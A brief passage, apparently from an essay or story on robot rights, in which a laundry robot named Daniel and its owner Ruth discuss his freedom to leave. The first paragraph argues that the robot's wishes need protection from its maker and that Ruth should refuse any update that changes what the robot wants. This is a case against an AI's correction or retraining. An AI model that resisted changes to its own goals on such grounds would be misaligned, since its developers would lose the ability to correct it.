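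A right to leave has to protect the laundry robot from its maker, who could otherwise remove the wish to leave as soon as it appeared. Ruth would have to refuse any update that changed what the robot wants, and the robot would need somewhere to recharge if it left.

If Daniel rejects these offers and tells Ruth she must own him or send him away, she should still refuse to own him. She can tell him that the job and the room are his if he wants them, and leave the offer open in case he comes back.
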